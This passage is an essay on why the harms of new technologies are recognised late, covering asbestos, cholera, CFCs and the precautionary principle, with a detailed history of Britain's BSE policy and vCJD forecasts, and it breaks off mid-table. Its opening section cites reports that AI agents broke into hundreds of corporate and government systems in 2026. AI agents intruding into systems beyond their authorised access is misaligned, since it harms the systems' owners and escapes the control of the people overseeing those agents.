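# Why the harms of new technologies are recognised late, and what this means for judging the risks of frontier AI

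## What it means for a harm to be recognised late

Governments and scientists have often accepted that a technology causes serious harm only years or decades after somebody first gave a credible reason to suspect it. One of the longest delays involved asbestos, a fibrous mineral used in boiler insulation, housing and consumer goods. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a factory inspector in the United Kingdom, wrote that asbestos dust had proved harmful wherever it hung in the air of a workroom, and that under a microscope its particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of fourteen case histories published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, opens with these two dates. In 2001 asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

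The question now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for two reasons. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves urged a slowdown. The Korea Times's *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes the same incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate. People who have followed the events therefore disagree about whether the incidents are an early warning.

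### Hazard, exposure, risk and latency

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Exposure is the contact that people or an ecosystem have with the hazard, including how much and for how long. Risk, in the everyday sense, is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, given people's actual exposure. For example, an asbestos sheet poses a very different risk when a builder saws it than when it lies in a warehouse, although the hazard is the same.

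Latency is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of its harm. It is hours for cholera and decades for asbestos, and it largely determines how much people can learn from observation. When cholera struck central London in 1854, the physician John Snow found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died around Golden Square in the first days of the outbreak had drunk from one popular pump in Broad Street. On 7 September he recommended that the authorities disable the pump, and they removed its handle the next day. If the disease had taken thirty years to appear, the victims would have moved away long before, and few would have remembered which pump they had used.

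A long latency also means that people keep falling ill after their exposure has ended. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's director, wrote of "'pipelines' of unstoppable consequences" in his preface to the collection edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001). The estimate at the time was that past asbestos exposure would cause a further 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over 35 years.

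An early warning, such as Deane's report, is a published or documented reason to suspect harm that dates from before experts and officials generally accepted the harm. Late recognition is official acceptance that a technology causes a harm that comes well after the first credible warning and after many people have been exposed. A warning should count as credible only if a careful reader at the time had grounds to take it seriously, because with hindsight one can find a warning about almost anything. The agency therefore wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times" rather than on what everybody learned afterwards.

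### The three delays

The hundred years between Deane's report and the British ban make a striking figure, but an uninformative one, because it lumps together delays of different kinds. It helps to split such a period into three:

- from first use of the technology to the first warning;
- from that warning to an expert risk assessment, which is a formal judgement by specialists, for the use of whoever must decide, of how likely and how serious the harm is;
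- from the assessment to effective control, meaning a measure that really does end or sharply reduce the exposure.

How long a technology goes without a warning depends on how long its harms take to appear and on whether anyone is looking for them. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the case histories together, reports that nobody systematically monitored the health effects of asbestos or of benzene, an industrial solvent, even as evidence accumulated. Nobody collated the data on benzene, and data on other hazards arrived slowly over decades. The chapter suggests that people may have assumed that evidence of any harm would emerge by itself in good time. Long-term monitoring and open-ended research are the obvious remedies.

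Once a warning exists, it can still go unheeded because the people who could order an assessment either do not hear of it or regard it as another profession's business. The editors call this "institutional ignorance", as opposed to "societal ignorance", in which nobody has the relevant knowledge. One of their examples is MTBE, a petrol additive that promised cleaner air. Specialists in engines, combustion and air pollution supplied the knowledge behind its introduction. Information that MTBE persisted in water and made the water taste and smell bad was available, but the appraisal essentially disregarded it. Further laboratory work would have done little to solve this kind of problem. The delay is shorter when warnings have a route to decision-makers and assessment panels draw on more than one discipline.

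Effective control of a harm can take a long time even when experts assess it early and well. In the late 1960s Britain's expert Swann Committee examined the routine feeding of antibiotics to livestock and foresaw many of the later problems, including bacterial resistance that could affect human patients. Its recommendations had some influence but then lost ground for decades, and researchers did not properly follow up its concerns until the 1990s. Money and power explain this delay better than a lack of knowledge does. Jiménez Beltrán points out that the costs of prevention are tangible, come soon and fall on identifiable parties, while the costs of inaction are vague, late and widely spread. He thought a lack of political will seemed even more important in these histories than a shortage of trusted information. The remedies are therefore legal and economic: powers to restrict a product,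 liability for the damage, and a ready substitute.

A reformer who mistakes one of these delays for another will work on the wrong problem. If experts reported the harm years ago, funding more research may even prolong the delay, because it gives everyone a respectable reason to wait.

The steps do not always come in this order. Officials removed the Broad Street pump handle while the leading medical bodies still rejected Snow's theory that dirty water spread cholera, and Robert Koch did not announce his discovery of the bacterium until 1884. An assessment also does not guarantee recognition, since experts can examine a real harm and conclude that it is absent. Each historical case below ends with its dates listed under these three delays.

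### Two ways of being wrong

A long delay looks bad once the harm has proved real, but officials who receive a warning do not yet know whether it will. They can miss a real harm (a false negative, or Type II error) or act on one that does not exist (a false positive, or Type I error). From here on, "false alarm" means a warning that led to restrictions or costs although the feared harm was absent or negligible.

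Scientists guard mainly against false positives. They usually claim an effect only when chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% or 1% of the time. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter threshold makes them miss more real effects. The European Environment Agency's editors argue that this bias is not sound public policy when the missed effects are human or environmental disasters. They also accept that too much precaution leads to lost innovations and lines of research, and that keeping a restriction is in no way precautionary once good research has shown the concern to be unfounded.

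A small piece of arithmetic shows why the right amount of proof varies from case to case. Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C*, that inaction costs *H* if the harm is real, that action would prevent the whole of *H*, and that the probability of the harm being real is *p*. Acting is then cheaper on average when *pH* > *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / *H*.

For the Broad Street pump, *C* was the annoyance of people who had to fetch water elsewhere and *H* was a continuing epidemic, so even a modest probability justified taking off the handle. When a precaution would be nearly as bad as the harm, only near-certainty justifies it. Legal and regulatory practice uses many such thresholds, from "reasonable grounds for concern" up to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. The European Environment Agency describes the choice among them as a political decision with ethical implications,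 because it determines who bears the consequences of each kind of mistake. The formula is only a rough guide, though. The agency's editors deny that anyone can credibly reduce the pros and cons of such a decision to a single figure, since the gains and losses have no common unit and fall on different groups of people.

A common confusion distorts estimates of *p*. "There is no evidence of harm" may mean that investigators looked in a way that would have revealed a harm and found none, that they looked in a way that was bound to find little, or that nobody looked. Only the first is evidence of no harm. Suppose that one exposed person in 1,000 will develop a disease that otherwise never occurs. A study of 1,000 exposed people will still find no cases about 37% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times), yet the same rate means 10,000 cases among ten million exposed people. If the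 disease takes twenty years to appear and the study lasts five, it will find no cases whatever the true rate is. The editors give the example of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, where the British government kept citing an absence of evidence on questions that no researcher had yet set out to study.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The formula needs both *p* and *H*, and with a new technology one or both may be unknown. The European Environment Agency therefore distinguishes three states of knowledge that people ordinarily group together as "uncertainty". It uses "risk" more narrowly than the everyday sense above, only for cases where people know the possible harm and can estimate its probability. The agency dates its examples because the same substance can move from one state to another.

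| State of knowledge | Is the harm known? | Are the odds known? | The agency's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | Asbestos as a cause of respiratory disease and cancers, from 1965 |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 |
| Ignorance | No | No | CFCs and the ozone layer before 1974; asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer, before 1959 |

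Conventional risk assessment works for the harms in the first row. For those in the second, specialists can describe the harm and build scenarios, but any precise probability they gave would be a guess. Harms in the third row are missing from the calculation. For example, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and spray cans. These gases were stable and less dangerous to handle than the substances they replaced, and no assessor estimated the risk to the ozone layer because none had imagined it.

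Research often moves a question steadily up the table, but the editors record cases where it revealed how much was still unknown. The predictions of a Canadian model of interactions between fish species became less certain as scientists added more biological data, and intensive study of pollution in the Great Lakes raised new questions about why the bird populations there had crashed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

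David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know the consequences, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. Collingridge did not blame anyone for this. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, part of the reason is that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology as it spreads, and it attracts groups with an interest in keeping it.

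The dilemma connects the first of the three delays with the last. Factories, jobs and habits grow up around a product with each year that passes without a warning, so a late warning tends to meet stronger resistance than an early one would. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct when they discover a mistake.

As an account of history, however, the dilemma is too generous to decision-makers, because it is based on the assumption that knowledge arrives late. In many of its case studies, the European Environment Agency found that adequate information about a possible hazard existed well before regulators took decisive action, but either the right people did not get it in time or people found some reason to discount it. Collingridge's pattern fits CFCs before 1974 well but fits asbestos after 1898 badly, at least for damage to factory workers'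 lungs.

### The precautionary principle

Waiting for proof can mean waiting until control is difficult, so one response is to require less proof before acting. German scientists and officials developed this idea as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, in the 1970s, when they feared that air pollution was killing forests. Its best-known international form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted on 14 June 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Many laws now include the principle in some form, as Gee notes in *More or less precaution?*.

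The Rio wording is more modest than its reputation suggests. It rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but does not require bans. The threat has to be serious or irreversible, the measure has to be cost-effective, and states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The wording does not specify how much evidence is needed before a worry counts as a threat. Two years earlier, the countries around the North Sea had gone further by undertaking to avoid potentially damaging effects of substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to accumulate in living things, even with no scientific evidence of a causal link between emissions and effects.

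The North Sea version deals better with ignorance. Principle 15 applies only to a threat that somebody can name, so it suits cases of uncertainty, where people can describe the harm but cannot estimate its probability. It gives little help with a harm nobody has imagined. The agency's editors answer that one can often know how hard a technology will be to reverse without knowing what it will do. Chemists could have told from the start that CFCs would persist and spread around the globe, and that any problem would take many years to go away. If regulators had treated that as a warning sign, they would not have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer, but they would have had a reason to limit the release, monitor the atmosphere and keep alternatives in use.

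## BSE in Britain from the first cases to the announcement of March 1996

In 1986, British government vets identified BSE, a new brain disease of cattle. They recognised that people might catch it from beef but could not estimate how likely this was. The European Environment Agency calls this situation uncertainty, and officials therefore had grounds for a warning almost from the first diagnosis. The government nevertheless maintained for most of the next decade that beef was safe. It did not announce until 20 March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal disease from infected cattle.

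BSE is one of the transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, a group of untreatable and invariably fatal brain diseases. Sheep have one called scrapie, which farmers have known for at least 200 years, and the best-known human one is Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD). Scientists disagreed about what transmits these diseases. The most widely supported theory is that misshapen proteins called prions make healthy proteins in the brain change shape too, as summarised in the newspaper article *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'* (Connor, 2000).

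Two properties of the BSE agent mattered a great deal for policy. It survives temperatures that kill ordinary bacteria and viruses, and infected cattle look healthy during the long incubation period. In the late 1980s no test could reliably detect it in a live animal before symptoms appeared, so farmers and meat inspectors could not tell which healthy-looking cattle were infected.

### The rendering rules dropped after 1979

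BSE spread through cattle feed. Rendering plants cook slaughterhouse waste to separate the fat from the solids, and farmers had fed rendered waste to their livestock since at least the start of the twentieth century. Cattle ate the remains of sheep and of other cattle. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, recommended minimum processing standards for the industry because the practice could transmit, recycle and multiply pathogens. The Labour government lost that year's general election before it could follow the advice. The incoming Conservative government withdrew the proposed regulations as unnecessary and too restrictive, and left the industry to decide how to run its equipment.

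In *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, van Zwanenberg and Millstone treat this episode as an early warning. They admit that nobody yet knew whether the rules would have slowed the epidemic. Their caution seems right, because the agent is very resistant to heat. The Royal Commission was also worried about pathogens in general, not a particular brain disease.

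The United States set a more specific precedent in the mid-1970s, when its Department of Agriculture decided that sheep and goats with scrapie, or with known exposure to it, should not go into food for people or animals. The department wanted to protect other flocks, but it was also concerned about a possible link between scrapie and CJD. Britain took no similar step. Whether one would have prevented BSE depends on whether BSE came from scrapie, and the same question later determined how worried officials were about beef.

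### Twenty months inside the ministry

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. Its scientists suspected that cattle had caught the disease from feed containing infected sheep, and they quickly confirmed that feed was the main route. The ministry's veterinary officials recognised from the start that BSE might infect people, but they considered the probability acceptably low. In early 1988 an under secretary in the ministry's Animal Health Group wrote to colleagues that nobody had evidence that the disease could infect people, but that the ministry could not say there was no risk. He added that it had to face the possibility that BSE would spread to another species.

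Few people outside the ministry could assess that possibility, because few had heard of the disease. A scientist at the ministry's Central Veterinary Laboratory later recalled that from December 1986 staff worked under strict confidentiality and could not discuss the disease with outsiders. During the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted information even within the State Veterinary Service. Most research scientists and doctors learned of BSE only in early 1988, as did senior officials and ministers in other departments. This institutional ignorance was deliberate, because the ministry had chosen not to tell the people best able to judge the danger to human health.

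Officials recorded their reasons at the time. When the Chief Veterinary Officer first told his minister about BSE, he warned of serious implications for exports and advised against restrictions. He feared that ill-informed publicity would prompt "hysterical demands" for draconian measures and lead other countries to reject British cattle. The ministry also declined at first to make BSE notifiable, which would have obliged farmers to report cases, although it needed those reports to count them. One official objected that the public might infer that meat or milk was dangerous.

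The government's options at this stage ranged widely and differed enormously in cost. Eradicating the disease would have required slaughtering almost the entire national herd, because nearly all dairy herds had eaten feed containing meat and bone meal, most beef cattle came from dairy herds, and nobody knew which batches of feed carried the agent. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, this might have cost £12 billion to £15 billion. They reached the upper figure by multiplying the compensation farmers received in 1996, £865 a cow, by about 12 million cattle (some £10.4 billion) and adding the costs of slaughter, incineration and lost employment. This estimate is a later reconstruction that ministers did not have in 1987.

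The government could have stopped the sale of visibly sick cattle for food at little cost. Official records show about 1,200 cases of BSE in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and the true number must have been higher. Most of these animals went for human consumption. Compensation for them would have cost about £1.5 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of eradication. The government could have gone further by keeping whole affected herds out of the food supply, or by banning the tissues it suspected of carrying the agent.

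In February 1988, as cases multiplied and journalists took an interest, senior officials recommended slaughtering the sick cattle and compensating their owners. They argued privately that the public would otherwise hold the government responsible if BSE turned out to infect people. The Agriculture Minister, John MacGregor, rejected the advice, and none of his stated reasons concerned how likely BSE was to infect people. His private secretary recorded that MacGregor did not see how to proceed without knowing which savings would pay for it. The minister also noted that sugar beet growers were using the same argument for compensation, which the government had publicly rejected, and he thought that acting would make the export position much worse.

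MacGregor's decision had the unintended effect of bringing in the Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior doctor. Because ministers were now knowingly leaving sick cattle in the food supply, their officials advised them that they needed his support. He first heard of BSE in March 1988, about sixteen months after the ministry had acknowledged it, and insisted on a committee of outside experts. In May, before the committee had met, senior government advisers took part in a meeting at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, which concluded that BSE "may be transmissible to humans". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone know of no earlier official document in which anyone put the probability of human infection above remote.

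### The scrapie hypothesis

The advisers at that meeting reasoned by analogy with scrapie and CJD. Most of the reassurance the public heard over the next eight years was also based on an analogy with scrapie, but this one led to the opposite conclusion.

According to the scrapie hypothesis, BSE was the sheep disease in a new host. This was a sensible first guess, because the damage in the brains of sick cattle closely resembled the damage that scrapie causes, scrapie was widespread in British flocks, and renderers routinely put sheep remains into cattle feed. The hypothesis was also reassuring, because nobody had found evidence that eating meat from infected sheep caused CJD. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, beef from infected cattle should be harmless too.

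This argument held only if BSE had come from scrapie and the agent had remained harmless to people after passing through cattle. If an official in 1988 had given each condition an 80% chance, the argument would have had only a 64% chance of holding (0.8 × 0.8). In the other 36% of cases, beef might still have been safe, but the history of scrapie would have given no reason to think so.

Officials had grounds from the beginning to doubt the second step. Experiments that Richard Kimberlin and colleagues published in 1987 indicated that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to another species, researchers could not predict which species it would then infect. Even proof that BSE came from sheep would therefore not have shown whether it could infect people. The natural test of the first step was to feed scrapie-infected rations to cattle and see whether they developed BSE, but nobody began that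 experiment until 1996. The disease takes years to develop, but an experiment begun early might still have given an answer well before the first human cases.

### The Southwood Working Party

The Chief Medical Officer had asked for a group of experts, and this became the Southwood Working Party. Its chairman was Sir Richard Southwood, professor of zoology at Oxford, and its other members were Sir Anthony Epstein, W. B. Martin and Lord Walton. They first met on 20 June 1988 and insisted that day that visibly sick cattle should no longer go into food for people or animals, and that farmers should be compensated. MacGregor had turned this down four months earlier.

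Also on 20 June, the ministry announced a ban on feeding potentially contaminated ruminant protein to ruminants, cud-chewing animals such as cattle and sheep. The ban addressed the cause of the epidemic, but farmers could still give the same protein to pigs and poultry. Ministry officials had considered and rejected a ban covering all livestock because renderers sold most of their animal protein as pig and poultry feed. Keith Meldrum, who became Chief Veterinary Officer that year, admitted privately in June that nobody knew whether BSE could establish itself in pigs. Because pig and poultry feed could still contain the protein, it contaminated cattle feed for about the next six years and greatly prolonged the epidemic.

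In February 1989 the Working Party described the risk to people as remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgement proved wrong. A reader who sees only the first statement will conclude that there was little to worry about. "Remote" was a judgement, because the members had no figures from which to calculate a probability. Nobody knew which cattle tissues were free of the agent, how much of it the other tissues held at each stage of incubation, or whether there was a dose too small to harm anyone.

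The Working Party's recommendations did not cover the many cattle that were incubating the disease without yet showing signs of it, although their tissues also carried the agent. No test could identify these animals while they were alive, so the government could only deal with them by imposing controls on every animal in the country, for example by banning all cattle brains from human food. In March 1996 Southwood told New Scientist that the members had thought such a ban "a no-goer", because the ministry already considered their proposals "pretty revolutionary". He was speaking nearly eight years after the event and had reason to account for the omission, but his explanation is plausible, given that ministers had refused to pay even for visibly sick animals until his committee insisted on it.

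Readers of the report could not see this political judgement. They saw recommendations from four eminent scientists and would naturally assume that there was no scientific need for any measure the report left out. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone consider this one of the main reasons the reassurance lasted so long. Ministers could claim to be following the scientists' advice exactly, although the scientists had trimmed that advice to what they thought ministers would accept. As a result, neither side had to defend in public letting people go on eating the brains of apparently healthy cattle.

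### The offal ban and its gaps

Nine months after the report, in November 1989, the ministry banned cattle brains and certain other offal from human food after all. It seems to have acted more out of commercial embarrassment than because of any new finding. One of the government's expert advisers had told officials in confidence that, as a private consultant to the pet food industry, he had recommended that it stop using bovine offal. The pet food and meat products industries then both told the ministry that they would remove bovine offal from their products anyway, and ministers did not want to be seen to lag behind them.

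The ministry banned the tissues that abattoirs could remove most easily and that had the lowest commercial value. No experiment had yet shown which organs of infected cattle carried the agent, so officials had to reason from other species. By that reasoning, lymph nodes and peripheral nerves were almost certainly highly infectious, but slaughtermen had no practical way of removing them. The liver probably carried the agent too, at lower levels, but it was worth money.

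It also exempted cattle under six months old. Abattoirs did not normally split the carcasses of calves, and removing the spinal cords would have raised their costs. The exemption made sense only if cows could not pass BSE to their calves. Scientists already knew that ewes pass scrapie to their lambs, yet the ministry did not begin funding research on whether the same happened with BSE in cattle until 1989. Officials thus relied on the comparison with scrapie when it suggested that beef was safe, but set it aside when it suggested that calves might be infected.

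Meanwhile people had been eating infected animals. The researcher Stephen Dealler estimated in 1996 that between mid-1988, when sick cattle were supposed to leave the food supply, and the end of 1989, the British public ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the average incubation period. Ministry records for the preceding eighteen months contain only about 1,200 visible cases. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because the epidemic was growing quickly, but the difference suggests that a rule against visibly sick animals could achieve little by itself. A random survey of carcasses in abattoirs would have produced better estimates than Dealler's calculation, at fairly low cost. British researchers carried out only one such survey, in 1999, and they confined it to cattle that could not legally enter human food.

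### How the warning dropped out

In May 1990 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, the government's expert panel on these diseases, told policy-makers that, given what was known, nobody would be justified in stating categorically that there was no risk to humans. On 7 June the Agriculture Minister assured MPs that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that science had clearly shown this. He turned a judgement that the risk was small into a claim that there was none, and left out the warning about what would follow if the judgement was wrong.

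One document shows how this could happen without anybody telling a plain lie. Also in 1990, the committee drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the Chief Medical Officer. According to the draft, the ban did not cover some edible offal in which researchers had occasionally found low levels of infectivity, and no scientist could give an absolute guarantee that British beef was safe. The draft then circulated in the Department of Health and the Ministry of Agriculture for amendments. The ministry official who sent the later version to ministers told them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had gone. A minister who read only that version would have read a milder account than the scientists had written.

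After ministers had promised complete safety, further precautions were awkward because each one implied that the previous rules had left a danger. Mechanically recovered meat, which machines strip from the bones after butchering, was widely known to contain scraps of nervous tissue. People at a ministry meeting in September 1989 recognised the possible danger. They also noted that they might easily have to concede that materials outside the proposed ban were dangerous, and they agreed not to raise the matter.

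The same thing happened over a cheaper measure in February 1990. The Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the rules in slaughterhouses, pointed out that workers who removed a cow's brain would inevitably contaminate the head meat. It recommended cutting off the meat before opening the skull. Agriculture ministers had qualms about the existing practice and felt they should ban it, but civil servants talked them out of it. The civil servants argued that new rules would fuel debate about BSE and lead to demands for action on spinal cords, then on nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove from a carcass.

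The reassurance also weakened the existing rules. The ministry had insisted that the offal ban was scientifically unnecessary, so it could hardly persuade abattoirs that lives depended on it. A representative of those responsible for enforcement said that they had understood the rules to be perhaps "a bit of window dressing". When enforcement officers made unannounced visits in 1995, they found about 48% of abattoirs failing to comply. This figure does not show how much infected tissue reached consumers, and some breaches were presumably worse than others. Still, ministers had been telling the public that the 1989 controls kept all potentially contaminated material out of food.

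### From the infected cats to March 1996

From 1990 onwards, vets found that domestic cats had caught BSE through their food. Wherever BSE had come from, it could infect a species that scrapie could not. The long record of people eating mutton without harm had been the main reason for confidence that people could not catch BSE. That record was no longer a good guide to the safety of beef, although the cases in cats did not prove that people were susceptible.

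Ministers did not get this message clearly. According to *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, Times Higher Education's summary of the later public inquiry's criticisms of individuals, the inquiry found that Meldrum should not have given the minister the impression that a connection between BSE and the infected cat of 1990 was unlikely. It also found that he should have considered contamination of feed in mills and anticipated serious problems in enforcing the ban on offal in animal feed.

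BSE was also spreading to other countries. Britain had banned meat and bone meal, the suspected source of infection, from its own cattle feed in June 1988 but went on exporting it. Exports to the rest of the European Community rose from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989. In the summer of 1989 the European Commission asked Britain to ban these exports, and Britain refused. The Commission also acted late, and did not impose a Community-wide ban on feeding meat and bone meal to ruminants until 1994.

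In 1995 doctors began finding an unusual form of CJD in exceptionally young people. These patients lived in the country with the BSE epidemic and fell ill some years after it began, which was circumstantial evidence of a connection. In March 1996 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee concluded that food contaminated with BSE was the most probable cause, and the government announced this on 20 March. The disease, now called variant CJD (vCJD), had killed 86 people by February 2001. Studies in 1996 and 1997 found that vCJD and BSE had matching pathology and clinical features, and that both differed from scrapie and ordinary CJD.

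The announcement also ended British beef exports, worth £700 million a year, which officials had been anxious to protect since 1986.

### Two readings of the same documents

In December 1997 the new Labour government announced a public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. Its terms of reference guarded against hindsight by requiring the three members to judge the official response up to 20 March 1996 "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time" (BSE Inquiry, 2000). They took evidence from more than 600 witnesses, published the transcripts as they went, and produced a sixteen-volume report in October 2000, almost two years late.

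Phillips and his colleagues found that the government had been anxious to act in the best interests of human health, and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. They thought most of the measures were right, but that officials often introduced them late, designed them badly or failed to enforce them. They severely criticised the government's public statements, which had followed an approach "whose object was sedation". According to Hansard (2001), the official record of parliamentary debates, the Agriculture Minister Nick Brown told the Commons that the inquiry had also found a tendency to deride dissident scientists. Ministers had relied too heavily on advisory committees for policy decisions, the scientists had not always received full information on how well abattoirs followed the rules, and nobody had made contingency plans for a link with human disease. Brown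 added that Phillips did not blame the tragedy on any one person.

The inquiry also rejected the scrapie hypothesis. "BSE is a new, and more potent disease than scrapie", Phillips said at the launch, as Connor reported. Phillips thought the infection had come from a single source and spread widely, as renderers turned affected cattle into feed for more cattle, before anybody noticed a new disease. Nobody knew how the first animal had caught it. If Phillips was right, an American-style ban on scrapie-infected sheep in feed would not have prevented the epidemic, but a ban on feeding cattle to cattle would have.

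Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find the inquiry's verdict on motives hard to reconcile with its own evidence. They trace the trouble to the double role of the Ministry of Agriculture, which had to promote the economic interests of farmers and the food industry and also protect the public from unsafe food. They argue that when these duties conflicted, the ministry covertly put sales first. They rely mainly on what officials wrote at the time: the Chief Veterinary Officer's warning about exports, the note of MacGregor's reasons, and the decision not to raise the danger of mechanically recovered meat. They also point to the ministry's consistent refusal to involve the Public Health Laboratory Service, which normally tracked new diseases in the United Kingdom. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales recalled that officials feared involving it would amount to admitting a possible risk to human health.

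Their evidence from abroad is thinner. They cite a research project on eleven European countries, which found that governments generally took fewer precautions where one institution both sponsored the industry and protected consumers, as in Ireland, than where separate institutions did these two jobs, as in Austria. Their theory predicts this pattern, but eleven countries is a small sample, and the countries also differed in many other ways.

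The two accounts share most of their facts, since van Zwanenberg and Millstone draw heavily on the inquiry's transcripts and documents. They differ partly in what they set out to judge. Phillips had to be fair to named individuals. His inquiry notified witnesses of possible criticisms and let them reply, and this procedure favours charitable conclusions about intentions. Even so, Brown noted that the inquiry had rejected the evidence of two former Cabinet ministers on some points. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone were free to ask what the ministry was set up to do, and they concede that their short account is selective.

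Many policy-makers later defended their approach as ultra-precautionary. By the end of 1989 they had introduced the feed ban, the destruction of sick cattle and the offal ban, all several years before anyone identified a human case. If BSE had proved harmless to people, critics might now cite those measures as an expensive overreaction. This defence has some merit for the controls, but it does not excuse the secrecy of 1987 or the statement that beef was perfectly safe, because officials knew at the time that they lacked the necessary evidence.

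For the first twenty months, van Zwanenberg and Millstone's argument is the stronger one. MacGregor's reasons, recorded in the minute of February 1988, were public spending, an awkward precedent and exports. That spring also allows a rough comparison within one government. The Agriculture Ministry had delayed for well over a year, while the Chief Medical Officer, who had no responsibility for farmers, demanded expert advice soon after he heard of the problem. The ministry's double role explains less about the years after 1989. Officials at the Department of Health also had the chance to amend the committee's draft of 1990, and Southwood, an independent scientist, had limited his own recommendations. The government later accepted that the ministry's remit contained a fundamental contradiction, and it moved consumer protection to a new Food Standards Agency.

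The members of the Southwood Working Party thought that the inquiry had treated them unfairly. *Catalogue of papers and correspondence of Sir Richard Southwood FRS* (Alton and Thibeaud, 2002) lists their replies to three rounds of potential criticism between December 1998 and early 2000, during which the inquiry withdrew several points and revised others. Southwood wrote that he was distressed by what he saw as a selective and distorted draft account of the group's work. The members asked the inquiry to apply the Bolam test, a rule in English medical law that a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted in the same way. The inquiry refused. Their request raises a fair question about hindsight, but the Bolam test would be a lenient standard for judging advice to the public. If most scientists of the day would also have kept quiet about a measure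 because ministers were likely to dislike it, the public would still have received incomplete advice.

### The three delays

The technology in this case is the feeding of rendered animal remains to livestock.

- **From first use to first warning:** about seventy years. The practice dates from at least the start of the twentieth century, and the first documented warnings from the 1970s, when the United States restricted scrapie-infected carcasses and the Royal Commission asked for processing standards. For BSE itself the delay was close to zero, since officials recognised a possible danger to people as soon as vets diagnosed the disease in 1986.
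- **From warning to expert assessment:** nineteen months from the acknowledgement of the first cases in November 1986 to the Southwood Working Party's first meeting on 20 June 1988, and twenty-seven months to its report in February 1989.
- **From assessment to effective control:** between nine months and a little over seven years. The shorter figure runs to the offal ban of November 1989 and assumes that the ban removed most of the infectious tissue from human food despite its exemptions and poor enforcement. The longer one runs to March 1996, after which the government took cattle over thirty months old out of human food and introduced minimum standards for rendering. Official recognition that BSE could kill people came in the same month.

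## Forecasts of human deaths from BSE after 1996

When the British government accepted in March 1996 that BSE had probably killed people, doctors knew of ten patients. Nobody knew how many others were infected without symptoms, and over the next few years epidemiologists published forecasts ranging from a few dozen deaths to well over 100,000. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) puts the toll at 178 people in the United Kingdom and 232 worldwide. The last known British patient died in 2016.

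### How the models worked

The forecasters borrowed a method called back-calculation from AIDS research. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), a group at Imperial College London, explain it in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* with one equation:

*c*(*u*) = ∫ *f*(*u* − *t*) *I*(*t*) d*t*

Here *I*(*t*) is the number of new infections at time *t*, *f* is the distribution of incubation periods, and *c*(*u*) is the number of cases that appear at time *u*. The integral runs over all times before *u*. In words, this year's patients are the people who caught the infection ten years ago and have a ten-year incubation period, plus those who caught it eleven years ago and have an eleven-year one, and so on. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third.

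For cattle, the group knew that vets had confirmed more than 177,000 cases in Great Britain by the beginning of 2001, and that in feeding experiments the disease took about five years on average to develop. Farmers slaughtered most cattle at two to two and a half years old, so only about one infected animal in five became a confirmed case. The group calculated that about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the human food supply between 1980 and 1996.

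The modellers then measured human exposure by the number of infected cattle eaten each year. They multiplied this number by one factor for how easily the agent passes to people and another for susceptibility at each age. In the early models, they applied the result only to the roughly 40% of the population with the genetic type found in every patient tested by then. They spread the deaths over later years using an assumed distribution of incubation periods, subtracted the people who would die of something else first, and adjusted the unknown quantities until the predicted deaths matched the recorded ones.

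For people, however, the group had to adjust too many unknowns at once. Roy Anderson, one of its members, later told Prospect that they had not known how infectious the meat was or how long the incubation period lasted.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose everyone who will ever die of a disease caught it in the same year, and 20 of them died within seven years. Suppose also that incubation periods follow a bell curve and that nobody dies of anything else first.

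| Average incubation (standard deviation) | Share who die within 7 years | Total deaths implied | Deaths in years 8–10 | Deaths in years 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (3) | 15.9% | 126 | 43 | 43 |
| 25 years (6) | 0.135% | 14,800 | 72 | 245 |
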